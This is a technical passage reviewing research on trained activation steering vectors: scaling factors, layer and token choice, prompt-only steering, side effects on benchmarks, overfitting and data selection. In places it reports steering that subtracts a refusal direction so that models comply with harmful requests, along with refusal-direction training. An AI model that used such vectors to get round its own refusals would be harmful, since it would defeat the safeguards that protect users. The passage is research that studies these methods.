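Bao (2026), in the blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, attributes the sensitivity to how little a steering vector can express. Because the same vector is added to every activation, it can't compensate for a bad start the way a method whose edit depends on the activation can. In his sketch of the loss, which isn't based on measurements, a poor start puts the vector on a high, flat plateau, and too high a learning rate throws it back there.

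The best settings from the later search fit the theory only partly. For vectors that steer a few prompt tokens, the product of the two learning rates was between 0.4 and 0.8 in five of six cases, close to what a reciprocal rule suggests, but for vectors that act on every token it was between 0.0004 and 0.04. The rule concerns only how settings change with width, so these results don't contradict it, but they show that it gives little guidance on which values to try first.

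In some of these runs, training hardly changed the factor. On Gemma-2-9B with cross-entropy, the factor started at about 120, twice the square root of the model's width of 3,584. With a learning rate of 0.1 and about 108 training steps, Adam could move it by roughly 11. Consistent with this, the final factors varied little between concepts except on Gemma-2-2B, where the learning rate was ten times higher. The improvement on the larger Gemma model therefore probably came mostly from starting at a suitable factor rather than from adjusting it. Freezing the factor at 120 and training only the direction would test this.

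If that is right, the main problem with a factor of 1 is that it makes the training steps small. With a factor of 120 and a learning rate of 0.04, each step shifts an entry of $\alpha v$ by up to about 4.8. Adam's step size doesn't depend on the overall scale of the gradient, so training with a factor of 1, a learning rate of 4.8 and a starting vector 120 times as long would give almost the same result.

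The advantage of trained factors over sampled ones is also uncertain. Bao and colleagues searched a grid of 192 settings for each Gemma model and loss, compared with 72 runs for Wu and colleagues. Factor selection is also noisy because it uses only five of the ten instructions. When Bao and colleagues repeated the selection with a preference loss on Gemma-2-9B, scores ranged from 0.831 to 0.906 across random splits. On the same model, training the factor raised the score by 0.033 with cross-entropy but lowered it slightly with the preference loss, from 0.892 to 0.886.

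### Which length to aim for

A researcher has to choose the limit whichever method enforces it. One option is to copy the length of the mean-difference vector, as Aravindan and colleagues did. This makes sense when the new vector replaces a mean-difference vector that already works, but less so for a new behaviour, because the length depends on how often the concept appears in the texts as well as how strongly the model represents it. For example, if a concept shows up in only a tenth of the tokens and shifts their activations by 50, averaging over all tokens gives a vector of length 5. The scaling analysis doesn't help with untrained vectors either, and Bao and colleagues consider factor selection unavoidable for them.

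The typical length of an activation at the chosen layer is a better starting point, because it fixes the relative strength after normalisation. Wu and colleagues chose their training factors so that $\|\alpha v\|$ would roughly match it. The right factors differ a lot between models. Bao and colleagues used factors from 20 to 200 on Qwen2.5-32B, ten times those for the Gemma models. When they tripled these to 60 to 600, the steering score fell by 40% to 50%, from 0.798 to about 0.406 with cross-entropy and from 0.947 to about 0.555 with a preference loss. But a vector as long as the activation already steers strongly, leaving 71% of the original content, so this length works better as an upper limit than as a target.

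The third option is to search over lengths, judging the text that the steered model writes at each one. Only this option measures the outcome directly, but a search that uses too few answers overfits. On Qwen, choosing each cross-entropy vector's factor on the same instructions used for the final score gave 0.952, compared with 0.798 when the instructions were separate. Part of that gap is luck, because the highest of 14 noisy averages tends to be too high. Better selection could gain the rest, so testing each factor on more instructions may be worthwhile.

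A search for the best length also needs to measure damage to the model's other abilities, because the length that steers best can severely harm them. The table shows the trade-off that Bao and colleagues found when they reduced the factors of their jointly trained cross-entropy vectors. The steering scores come from prompts that told the model to avoid the concept.

| Model and factor | General knowledge | Arithmetic | Steering score |
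|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, unsteered | 74.0% | 93.0% | – |
| Full factor | 54.2% | 8.6% | 0.791 |
| 80% of the factor | 67.2% | 32.4% | 0.328 |
| 50% of the factor | 71.4% | 75.2% | 0.124 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, unsteered | 74.0% | 97.0% | – |
| Full factor | 41.1% | 6.6% | 0.914 |
| 80% of the factor | 51.5% | 32.7% | 0.665 |
| 50% of the factor | 62.7% | 82.0% | 0.149 |

Halving the factor restored most of the arithmetic accuracy on both models but left the steering score close to that of asking for the concept in the prompt (0.080 on Gemma and 0.125 on Qwen). The tradeoff was worse on Gemma-2-2B, which at half strength solved 33.6% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 79% unsteered, and had a steering score of only 0.095. Small changes in length had large effects, which is consistent with Mack's narrow range of useful radii.

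The steering test is harsh, and the shortened vectors might do better on ordinary questions. Training under a tighter cap from the start could also produce a direction that works better at a shorter length.

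## At which layer and on which tokens should the vector act?

Shortening a vector weakens it equally at every token. A researcher can also intervene less by adding the vector at one layer instead of all of them, or on a few tokens instead of the whole text. The choice of layer and tokens also affects what the vector can learn.

### What each depth offers

A vector added after the last layer has the same effect on every prompt and at every position, because no later layer processes it. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the final activation into logits, then, ignoring the last normalisation step, adding $\alpha v$ changes the logits by $\alpha W v$. The vector therefore favours or avoids the same words regardless of context.

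Suppose a last-layer vector adds 3 to the logit of "To". At the start of an answer, where "To" might have a probability of 0.2, this raises it to 0.83. In the middle of a sentence, where the probability might be 0.0001, it rises only to 0.002. This is why the last-layer vector that Sinii and colleagues trained on maths problems worked mostly through the first word of the answer. The vector still acts on all the later words, which may be harmful. On Llama, adding "Step" to the prompt beat the last-layer vector under greedy decoding.

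A vector added one layer before the last can still act through the final layer. In Qwen, that vector acted mainly through the final MLP and hardly changed which tokens attended to which. It made the model more likely to use words about procedure, such as "calculations" instead of "solution".

A vector at a middle layer passes through many more attention steps and MLPs, which can make its effect depend on the prompt. Sinii and colleagues tracked how the shift caused by each vector changed through the rest of the network. One layer later, the shift was nearly the same for every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the average shift. It varied more across tokens in later layers, though the similarity stayed above 0.3. The shift was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at those later layers, so a vector trained at layer 10 is probably a poor substitute for one trained at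 layer 20. At the end of the network, however, the average shifts caused by vectors at all layers but the last had similarities of at least 0.75 to each other.

The layer therefore affects what a vector can learn from a loss. At the last layer, a vector trained with cross-entropy can learn little more than which words the target texts use more often than the model does, and one trained with a preference loss can learn only which words separate the preferred texts from the rejected ones. At a middle layer, a vector can use whatever the later layers already do with a topic or a tone.

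### Layer sweeps for trained vectors

Sinii and colleagues ran the most detailed sweep, using reinforcement learning to train a separate vector at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks for some of these layers, with answers sampled from the model's probabilities.

| Where the vector acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% |
| Layer 0 | 35.1% |
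| Layer 7 | 37.3% |
| Layer 14 | 40.0% |
| Layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Layer 27 (last) | 29.4% |
| All layers, one vector each | 42.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

The middle layers were best, but by a small margin, and even the first layer gave most of the gain. Subramani and colleagues, by contrast, found that vectors at the bottom of GPT-2 recovered sentences poorly. The results may differ because reproducing an exact sentence is a different task from reasoning better.

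Steering at layers 23 and 24 worked much worse than at the neighbouring layers. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A researcher who tried only layer 24 might have concluded that steering doesn't work on this model, so it is worth testing a few layers some distance apart.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the best results also came from the first half of the network, with 24.7% at layer 9 and 24.5% at layer 12. Steering at layer 0 scored 21.0%, and the unsteered model scored 11.7%.

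These gains look larger than they are because random sampling lowers the unsteered models' scores. With greedy decoding, the unsteered Qwen scored 24.8%, so the vectors partly learned to make the model less random. Several single-layer vectors matched the all-layer ones under greedy decoding.

There is less evidence about vectors trained on target texts. The AxBench comparisons cover only two layers for each Gemma-2 model, and both cross-entropy and RePS vectors scored lower at the deeper layer.

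### Inherited middle layers

Many studies of trained vectors take a middle layer from earlier work instead of running a sweep. Bao and colleagues used layer 10 for Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 for Gemma-2-9B and layer 32 for Qwen2.5-32B, because earlier studies had found that middle layers usually work best. *TrustMI* (2026), which steers how much an assistant trusts its user, chose layer 13 for three models for similar reasons.

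The earlier work often concerns untrained vectors. Cao and colleagues took layer 15 for Llama-2 from a published sweep of mean-difference vectors. For Mistral 7B, they ran a similar sweep themselves on 50 questions and chose layer 13. Their method, BiPO, beat mean-difference vectors at layers chosen to suit those vectors, which makes the comparison more convincing, but BiPO may have done even better at other layers.

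In layer sweeps, untrained vectors tend to work best in the middle layers. In *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025), vectors for refusing malicious instructions worked best at about layers 8 to 13. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* tested every layer and kept the one with the most balanced effect when adding and subtracting the vector.

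However, steering at the middle layer sometimes has no effect. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, scored how easily a concept can be read off at each layer by applying the model's output matrix directly to that layer's activations. In a demonstration on Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B, steering at the layer with the recommended score changed the models' completions, while steering at the middle layer changed neither model's. Across 24 simple concepts and five models, the rank correlation between the score and how well steering worked at each layer ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

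*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) also uses activations to choose which layers to test. Its three top-ranked layers recovered a median of 100% of the best layer's improvement for vectors built by averaging over tokens, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. When the method used only the last token, the median fell to 90%, and on Qwen the chosen layers were far from the best for several behaviours. These scores might not find the best layer for a trained vector, which only needs a layer where some direction produces the right output, even if the concept is hard to read there.

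There may not be a single best layer for all inputs either. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs a small model with four inputs, two of which respond best to steering at the first layer and two at the second. Steering an input at the other layer pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. The example doesn't show how common this is in real models.

### One layer or all of them

Training vectors at every layer provides more parameters to adjust than training one at a single layer. Sinii and colleagues' all-layer vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning on both Qwen and Llama. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) had already found that such vectors can recover the maths performance of fully fine-tuned models. In Sinii and colleagues' tests, the best single layer was only about three points behind on Qwen and one point behind on Llama. *TrustMI* compared a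 BiPO vector at layer 13 with vectors at all layers and found that the single-layer vector had the same kind of effect, but weaker.

The drawback of all-layer steering is that the additions accumulate. A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream, so 28 vectors of length 10 pointing the same way move the final activation by 280, before counting how the layers respond. If the vectors are all perpendicular to one another, the total is about 53. Capping each vector's length therefore only loosely limits the whole intervention, and a fair comparison with single-layer steering would need to match the total effect.

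Vectors trained together at several layers are harder to explain individually, because later vectors can compensate for earlier ones. A single layer is easier to search, cap and interpret, so it seems the better starting point unless it proves too weak.

Steering at a single layer can still have large side effects. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) chose a layer near the centre of the range where mean-difference steering worked, and added their vectors to every token. They tested pairs drawn from 67 behaviours on three models, and steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs. Random directions had almost no effect.

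### Steering only a few tokens of the prompt

Most researchers add the vector to every token, including those the model writes. Bao and colleagues' alternative, the Prompt-Only Steering Vector (PrOSV), acts on a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. It works in three steps:

1. While the model reads the prompt, the code adds $\alpha v$ to the chosen tokens at one layer.
2. The later layers compute keys and values, the quantities that attention uses to find and copy information, from these altered activations and store them.
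3. As the model writes its answer, each new token attends to the stored keys and values. The code adds nothing to the new tokens themselves.

Chat models wrap each prompt in a fixed template, so the steered tokens usually carry no content. In Gemma's template, the first two are the start-of-text and start-of-turn markers, and the last two are the word "model" and a line break. According to *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, even a more flexible method therefore has little information to use at these tokens. A version of LoReFT, whose edits normally depend on the activation, learned nearly the same direction there as the fixed vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.96.

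The choice of tokens also changes the training signal, because the vector's gradient is a sum over the steered tokens. With full-sequence steering, every response token contributes directly to this sum, which can push the vector towards the words of the target text. With prompt-only steering, most of the response can influence the vector only through attention, which probably makes it harder for the vector to promote a word at every position.

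Bao and colleagues compared token positions on ten concepts per model, using vectors whose direction and factor they trained together. The table gives the best overall steering score for each choice of positions, along with the best concept grade on Gemma-2-9B.

| Steered tokens | Gemma-2-2B, overall | Gemma-2-9B, overall | Qwen2.5-32B, overall | Gemma-2-9B, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.17 |
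| Whole prompt | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.41 |
| First 2 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Last 2 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| First 1 and last 1 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| First 2 and last 2 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| First 4 and last 4 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.09 |

Steering the whole prompt gave the highest concept grade on all three models but the lowest or joint-lowest overall score. This may be because the vector also changes the tokens of the question, so the model writes about the concept instead of what the user asked. Steering the first two and last two tokens gave the best overall score on all three models, but it beat steering only the first and last tokens by just 0.01 to 0.06.

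These scores are biased upward because Bao and colleagues report the best result from a grid of training settings. They also picked the best overall score and the best concept grade separately, so the two Gemma-2-9B columns may come from different vectors. On the full benchmark, prompt-only vectors still score higher than full-sequence ones, by 0.02 to 0.04 on the Gemma models and 0.12 to 0.13 on Qwen.

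Adding a full-sequence vector to only four tokens doesn't give the same result as using a prompt-only vector. For the same concept, the two kinds of vector had cosine similarities below 0.25. The prompt-only vectors had lengths of 10 to 40, while most full-sequence vectors were shorter than 10, so prompt-only steering changes fewer tokens but may change each one more.

### Damage to arithmetic and general knowledge

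Bao and colleagues used short versions of two benchmarks, tinyGSM8K for arithmetic and tinyMMLU for general knowledge, to test whether the vectors harm other abilities. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 50 concepts. "Preference" means a loss based on SimPO.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B arithmetic | Gemma-2-2B knowledge | Gemma-2-9B arithmetic | Gemma-2-9B knowledge | Qwen2.5-32B arithmetic | Qwen2.5-32B knowledge |
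|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 79.0 | 54.0 | 93.0 | 74.0 | 97.0 | 74.0 |
| Concept requested in the prompt | 61.0 | 53.7 | 88.6 | 62.1 | 93.4 | 63.8 |
| Full-sequence, cross-entropy | 10.7 | 41.5 | 8.6 | 54.2 | 6.6 | 41.1 |
| Prompt-only, cross-entropy | 50.5 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 55.4 | 78.2 | 58.4 |
| Full-sequence, preference | 5.6 | 37.8 | 4.2 | 41.3 | 6.9 | 39.2 |
| Prompt-only, preference | 50.3 | 51.3 | 66.8 | 56.2 | 79.2 | 59.2 |

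Full-sequence steering almost eliminated arithmetic ability on every model, while prompt-only steering preserved most of it. The benefit of prompt-only steering was smaller for general knowledge, at only 1.2 points on Gemma-2-9B with cross-entropy. A worked sum gives the vector more steps to disturb than a multiple-choice question, which needs only a short answer.

The preference loss did more damage than cross-entropy in five of the six full-sequence comparisons, by as much as 13 points on general knowledge. For prompt-only vectors, which acted on only four tokens, the two losses were within 1.6 points of each other.

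Prompt-only steering also beats a weakened full-sequence vector on arithmetic and on steering when the prompt tells the model to avoid the concept. On Gemma-2-9B, the prompt-only vector trained with cross-entropy scored 0.582 on this steering test, against 0.328 for the full-sequence vector at 80% of its steering factor. The weakened vector also did worse on arithmetic, at 32.4%, and it did worse on both tests on the other two models. But it did better on general knowledge on Gemma-2-9B, with 67.2% against 55.4%. At full strength, full-sequence vectors resisted prompts to avoid the concept better than prompt-only vectors did.

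Attention may explain part of the difference. Bao and colleagues examined one Gemma-2-2B answer to a question about baking a cake, steered with a vector for dates and publication details. When they steered the full sequence, tokens attended heavily to the start-of-text marker, and some attention heads almost stopped attending to the words of the question. When they steered only the prompt, the attention pattern stayed close to normal. This is only one example, but it fits the earlier calculation that adding the same large-norm vector to every token makes the tokens' activations more alike, and so harder for attention to distinguish.

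*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* gives an example of the damage. When asked about Rolf Dobelli's book *The Art of Thinking Clearly*, a model with a full-sequence vector for multimedia content claimed that the book incorporates videos. With a prompt-only vector, it said that the book's content often serves as the basis for videos, which could be true.

### How much the benchmarks show

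TinyGSM8K and tinyMMLU have only 100 questions each, so a difference of a few points between methods means little. Results also varied a lot between concepts. On Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation of arithmetic accuracy for prompt-only vectors was 17 points. Neither the small test sets nor this variation could explain a fall from 93% to 8.6%.

A second objection is that the test's two requirements conflict, since a model that must bring up an irrelevant concept will sometimes do the sum less well. Requesting the concept in the prompt lowered the score by 18 points on Gemma-2-2B, almost two thirds of the loss from prompt-only steering. On Gemma-2-9B it lowered the score by only 4.4 points, compared with 24.6 for prompt-only steering. The scoring adds to the conflict when the concept concerns programming, because Bao and colleagues count a steered model as wrong if it writes a correct Python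 program without stating the result.

The third objection is more serious. The arithmetic prompts include five worked examples and run to about 1,000 tokens, whereas the training prompts averaged fewer than 25. Over that distance, the prompt-only vectors lost much of their effect on the smaller models. The table shows steering scores on the arithmetic answers for vectors trained with cross-entropy.

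| Model | Concept, full-sequence | Concept, prompt-only | Overall, full-sequence | Overall, prompt-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.184 | 0.330 | 0.657 | 0.362 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.956 | 0.506 | 0.640 | 0.489 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.024 | 1.016 | 0.749 | 1.036 |

The Gemma models may therefore have preserved some of their arithmetic because the steering had worn off. The comparison is cleanest on Qwen, where both kinds of vector expressed the concept about equally, but the model solved 78.2% of the problems with the vector that acts on fewer tokens and 6.6% with the other. That is strong evidence that steering fewer tokens can reduce damage without weakening the steering, but it comes from one model. Training on longer prompts might help the smaller models, though Bao and colleagues didn't test this.

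### Choosing the tokens by their content

Fixed positions are a crude rule, since a vector may be needed only when a certain subject comes up. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead attach a gate to each steered layer, which sets the strength for each token between 0 and 1:

$$h \leftarrow (1-s)\,h + s\,T(h), \qquad s = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b).$$

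Here $T(h)$ is the activation after ordinary steering, and $\theta$ and $b$ come from a classifier that separates inputs that need steering from control inputs that don't. A token whose activation resembles the controls gets a strength near 0, so it stays almost unchanged.

They also trained the gate together with the steering. Without a further penalty, the gate settled close to 1 for every token, because nothing in the loss favoured closing it. They therefore added a term that penalises changes to activations on the control inputs, which act as a retain set. In their tests on reducing toxic text, the steering methods balanced lower toxicity and preserved ability better with gating than without it.

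Unlike steering only the prompt tokens, a gate can keep acting throughout a long answer, and it can leave unrelated text unchanged. But it needs examples of when not to steer, and it would be of little use for a vector meant to make the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer.

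## How do overfit and degenerate vectors arise, and how much data prevents them?

A steering vector can reach a low training loss and still be useless. It may have memorised the training texts, or learned something easier than the intended behaviour, such as the style of those texts. It may lower the loss by pushing activations into states the model never reaches on its own, or it may make the model repeat itself and write nonsense. The amount and variety of the training data and the number of training epochs affect all of these failures.

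### How much text one vector can hold

*ReFT* (2024), the paper that introduced LoReFT, tested how much a single vector can memorise by training an edit to make LLaMA-1 7B continue the prompt "ALIC#ID1->" with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The edit acted at one layer and only on the last token of the prompt, where it set the activation's component along a trained direction to a trained value. That takes 4,097 numbers, 4,096 for the direction and one for the value. Because the prompt was always the same, the activation before the edit was too, so the edit had the same effect as adding a fixed vector.

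After 1,000 passes over the text, the model reproduced the first 2,048 tokens without an error, and this worked in most layers. Past that length it failed abruptly, perhaps because LLaMA was not originally trained on longer sequences. The 13-billion-parameter model reproduced up to 2,560 tokens.

Much of that information was probably already in the model, because its original training data very likely included the book. Recovery was far worse when the book's words were scrambled, and neither model recovered more than 128 random tokens.

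These results allow a rough estimate of capacity. At most $1/p$ texts can have a probability of $p$ or more, so singling out one of them takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a random token carries about 15 bits and 128 of them carry about 1,900. In a second test, one direction and value stored about 3,800 bits, in the form of 256 pairs that each linked a numbered prompt to a random token. The prompts differed in this test, so the edit was no longer exactly a fixed vector.

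The texts used to train steering vectors need far fewer bits per token, because the model can predict most of their words. The 100-token concept text from the earlier example, with a log probability of −250, needs about 360 bits. A vector that holds 1,900 to 3,800 bits could therefore store five to ten such texts word for word, but 72 of them would need about 26,000 bits. Dunefsky's malicious snippet, which has a probability of $10^{-10}$ under an explicit instruction, needs only about 33 bits.

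A vector trained on a handful of texts can memorise them, but one trained on several dozen probably can't. This may underestimate how much a vector can memorise, since *ReFT* used untuned settings and acted on a single token. A vector can also memorise part of each text, such as its first few words.

### Learning the style or the format

A vector that can't memorize its training texts can still learn the wrong thing from them. *ReFT* trains a LoReFT on five answers from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses almost every question and explains why. One of the five questions was "What's 2+2?". The LoReFT had 32,772 trained parameters and again edited the last prompt token. Training for 100 passes over the data took less than 30 seconds.

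When asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, GOODY-2 warned that the question could promote the idea of breed superiority. Llama-2-chat with the trained edit said that it's important to "not manipulate or sway opinions" and called the choice a matter of personal preference. The tone carried over to a new question after training on five examples. The researchers wanted this tone, but the edit would probably have learned it even if they had wanted something else from those answers.

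Steering vectors can also easily learn the answer format. In *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, Bao trained vectors at every layer of Llama-7B to answer BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Accuracy rose from 38% to 56% with vectors on every token and to 63% with vectors on four prompt tokens, compared with 68.9% for LoRA. He concludes that such vectors probably can't add knowledge of the task but may help the model answer in the right format. About 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a vector that only taught the model to always answer "yes" would score almost as well as the four-token vectors.

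A shortcut like this still works on new examples from the same dataset, because they share the format. The same is true of the opening word "To", which explained much of the gain from Sinii and colleagues' last-layer vector.

### Activations the model never produces

Some losses score a model's activations instead of its text. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) uses one to make models more or less honest. It trains small changes to the weights rather than a fixed vector, but vectors can fail in the same way. The training data are pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "You are honest" and "You are dishonest", each followed by the same text. The data need no written or labeled answers. The loss compares the activations of the two prompts at a late layer. It rewards a change that moves their difference one way when scaled by 1 and the opposite way when scaled by −1.

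Clark found that training could get an excellent score without changing the model's behaviour, by pushing the activations for the honest and dishonest prompts apart without limit along a dimension the model wasn't using. Suppose the later layers use only the first entry of a two-entry activation. Moving the honest activation from $(0.1, 0)$ to $(0.1, 100)$ and the dishonest one from $(-0.1, 0)$ to $(-0.1, -100)$ increases the distance between them from 0.2 to about 200 without changing any of the model's answers. In a real model, the normalisation step would eventually shrink the first entry, so the generated text would also get worse.

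The finished method has two safeguards. The score counts only movement within a chosen eight-dimensional subspace and divides it by the total movement, so drifting elsewhere lowers it. The second safeguard limits how far steering may change the next-token probabilities. For each token, Clark adds up the absolute changes in probability and halves the sum, which gives the share of probability that steering has moved. The limit is

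$$\theta = 0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the unsteered model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. When the model is certain of the next token, steering may move about 9% of the probability. When it is torn equally between four tokens, the limit is 37%. Below the limit the penalty is zero, unlike a KL penalty, which pulls the steered model back however small the change. Above the limit it rises steeply, and the way Clark combines tokens stops a single incoherent one from disappearing in an average.

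Without this limit, Clark's score on Gemma-3-1B fell from 21.4 to 5.2, averaged over three random seeds. The score counts how many answers to moral dilemmas flip in the intended direction, with deductions for wrong flips and for flips on unrelated questions. Preference losses applied to activations made the output collapse, which Clark blames partly on the lack of such a limit.

The limit doesn't guarantee clean steering. Clark proves that the chance of the steered and unsteered texts diverging is at most the sum of the limits over all tokens. Even if the model is certain of every token, that sum passes 1 after 11 tokens, which makes the bound uninformative, though he expects models to recover from small errors better than the bound implies. His steering also flipped 47% of the answers to 40 control questions about topics such as arithmetic and favourite colours, compared with 13.4% for prompting.

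A loss on the output text doesn't reward a vector for using dimensions that don't affect the text, but any loss that measures distances between activations can. Mack and Turner's loss has this weakness, and they relied on a fixed vector length to limit it.

### From one example to a thousand

For mean-difference vectors, simple arithmetic shows what more data does. Suppose the activation difference in each pair of examples is a common part, which represents the behaviour, plus noise that is unrelated from one pair to the next. If the noise in a single pair is $k$ times as long as the common part, the average over $n$ pairs has a cosine similarity to the common part of about

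$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k^2/n}}.$$

| Pairs | Similarity, noise as long as the common part | Similarity, noise five times as long | Length of the average, noise five times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The last column gives the length as a multiple of the common part. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how consistent the examples are. Ten pairs may be enough for a behaviour that looks much the same in every text, while one that varies more may need hundreds.

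*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in real data. For each dataset, it compared vectors from subsets of increasing size with the vector from 500 samples, using 25 random subsets per size. Vectors converged with fewer samples on datasets whose activation differences agreed more, and those datasets were also easier to steer with. Convergence doesn't prove that a vector is right, because subsets of one dataset will agree more as they grow.

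The arithmetic also implies that vectors should get shorter with more data. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) observed this when it varied the number of examples for each behaviour and tried steering factors from 1 to 10. The raw differences shrank as the dataset grew, yet steering improved, and the paper concludes that collecting more pairs matters more than finding maximally different ones. For a vegan persona, the best steering factor was higher for vectors from larger datasets. This may be partly because vectors built from fewer examples are longer, so the same factor moves the activations further.

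Training averages gradients over examples rather than activations, so similar logic should apply. Dunefsky's vectors, each trained on one snippet, typically had a similarity of 0.27 to one another. On the same assumptions, an average of four such vectors would have about 60% of its squared length in the part they share, and an average of 25 about 90%. Nobody seems to have checked whether one vector trained on 25 snippets does as well.

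The number of passes over the data also matters. Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal direction converged within the first pass over the prompts, in fewer than 74 steps, so the loss on each new batch was measured on prompts the direction had not yet been trained on. That loss is a much more reliable sign of generalization than the loss after 1,000 passes over one text.

Training converged so quickly that fewer than 1,184 prompts of each kind might have been enough. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) trained steering vectors on image generators to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning. On a task that rewards legible text in the image, 64 distinct prompts were enough. But the training used about 10,000 images, or more than 150 per prompt, so the data were more varied than 64 examples would be.

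The amount of data needed also depends on the method. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 ways of changing a model's behaviour, most of them forms of steering, using the same 72 pairs of responses per concept. With less data, some methods kept much more of their improvement than others, so a dataset that is large enough for one loss may be too small for another.

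### Why variety matters more than number

Adding examples removes only the noise that differs between them. Suppose every training text shows the behaviour in the same chatty style, and the behaviour and the style contribute perpendicular components of equal length to the vector. The vector then points halfway between the two, with a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the behaviour, whether there are ten texts or ten thousand. If half of the texts are chatty and half are formal, the style components cancel and the vector points in the direction of the behaviour.

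Doubling the number of texts from one source makes a vector more stable but not more accurate. Adding a second source can help more than adding a hundred texts from the first. Preference training gets some of the same benefit when the two responses in each pair share a style, because learning that style then doesn't lower the loss.

Wollschläger and colleagues kept their harmful prompts varied by taking at most 256 from each of the many sources in the collection they used. They didn't test what happens without that limit, and there seems to be no experiment with trained vectors that holds the number of texts fixed and changes only their variety.

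### Choosing the examples

If examples differ in quality, careful selection might beat random sampling. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Genesis Steering* with mean-difference vectors for refusal. They hypothesized that the best examples are the ones the model was fine-tuned on, since these shaped its refusals. They used Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose data are not.

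Each vector was built from 128 refusals and 128 helpful answers. It was subtracted on harmful requests to make the model comply and added on harmless ones to make the model refuse, at every whole-number strength within a range. The steerability score is the share of prompts on which at least one strength produced the intended change in a coherent answer, averaged over the two directions, so a vector that works only one way scores badly.

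The score depended heavily on the source of the examples. Across seven safety datasets, it ranged from 0.730 to 0.990 on Tülu and from 0.667 to 0.960 on Llama. The datasets ranked in much the same order on both models, although Llama was not known to have trained on any of them, so having trained on a dataset explained little of its advantage.

Selecting examples within the data had less effect. When the fine-tuning data are unknown, a researcher can score each example by how likely the model is to have trained on it, for instance using the probability the model assigns to the response. Bodin and colleagues pooled the seven datasets, took the highest-scoring examples, and compared them with random samples of the same size. The table shows steerability and the share of prompts on which the text broke down at some steering strength.

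| Examples used | Tülu, steerability | Tülu, broken | Llama, steerability | Llama, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.966 | 2.9% | 0.943 | 3.9% |
| Whole pool | 0.973 | 2.2% | 0.950 | 3.2% |
| Best by agreement with the model's predictions | 0.979 | 1.6% | 0.885 | 9.1% |
| Best by a likelihood score | 0.974 | 2.0% | 0.489 | 40.9% |
| Best by several scores combined | 0.979 | 1.6% | 0.837 | 13.6% |
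| Worst by several scores combined | 0.959 | 3.3% | 0.933 | 2.6% |

On Tülu, selection improved on random draws by about 0.01, which is within the range of the random draws (0.949 to 0.981). On Llama, selection hurt, and the worst-ranked examples produced better vectors than the best-ranked ones. Bodin and colleagues suggest that selection on Llama reduced the separation between refusals and helpful answers. When examples were selected by the likelihood score, the vector produced broken text on four prompts in ten. Broken text usually comes from a vector that is too long, or from a loss that rewards making a text unlikely. Here, though, only the examples changed, while the method and the range of strengths stayed the same.

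Random draws of 256 examples also did nearly as well as the whole pool, so extra data from the same sources added little. The score may hide some differences, because most values are close to 1 and because it uses the best steering strength for each prompt, whereas a user has to pick one strength for all prompts.

Bodin and colleagues leave open whether selection helps trained vectors. It may have a larger effect on them than on averaged vectors, because a mean weights every example equally, whereas the cross-entropy gradient is largest on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. A few odd texts can therefore pull a trained vector further than they would pull an average.

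### Different seeds, different vectors

Training starts from a random initialization and shuffles the data, so two runs with the same settings give different vectors. Whether this matters depends on the method. *ReFT* trained constant offsets, which amount to steering vectors, on arithmetic reasoning. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 31.3% for LLaMA-7B and 39.5% for LLaMA-13B, with standard deviations over three seeds of only 0.47 and 0.81 points.

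Clark's method was far less stable, with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points on scores that were mostly below 40. Its average score on Gemma-3-1B was 31.2 in the main comparison and 21.4 in the tests that removed components. On models with more than 4 billion weights, most random starts failed, and the same configuration could succeed with one seed and fail with another. The 43.9 he reports for Gemma-3-12B is the best result of an exploratory search, so it is weak evidence of typical performance.

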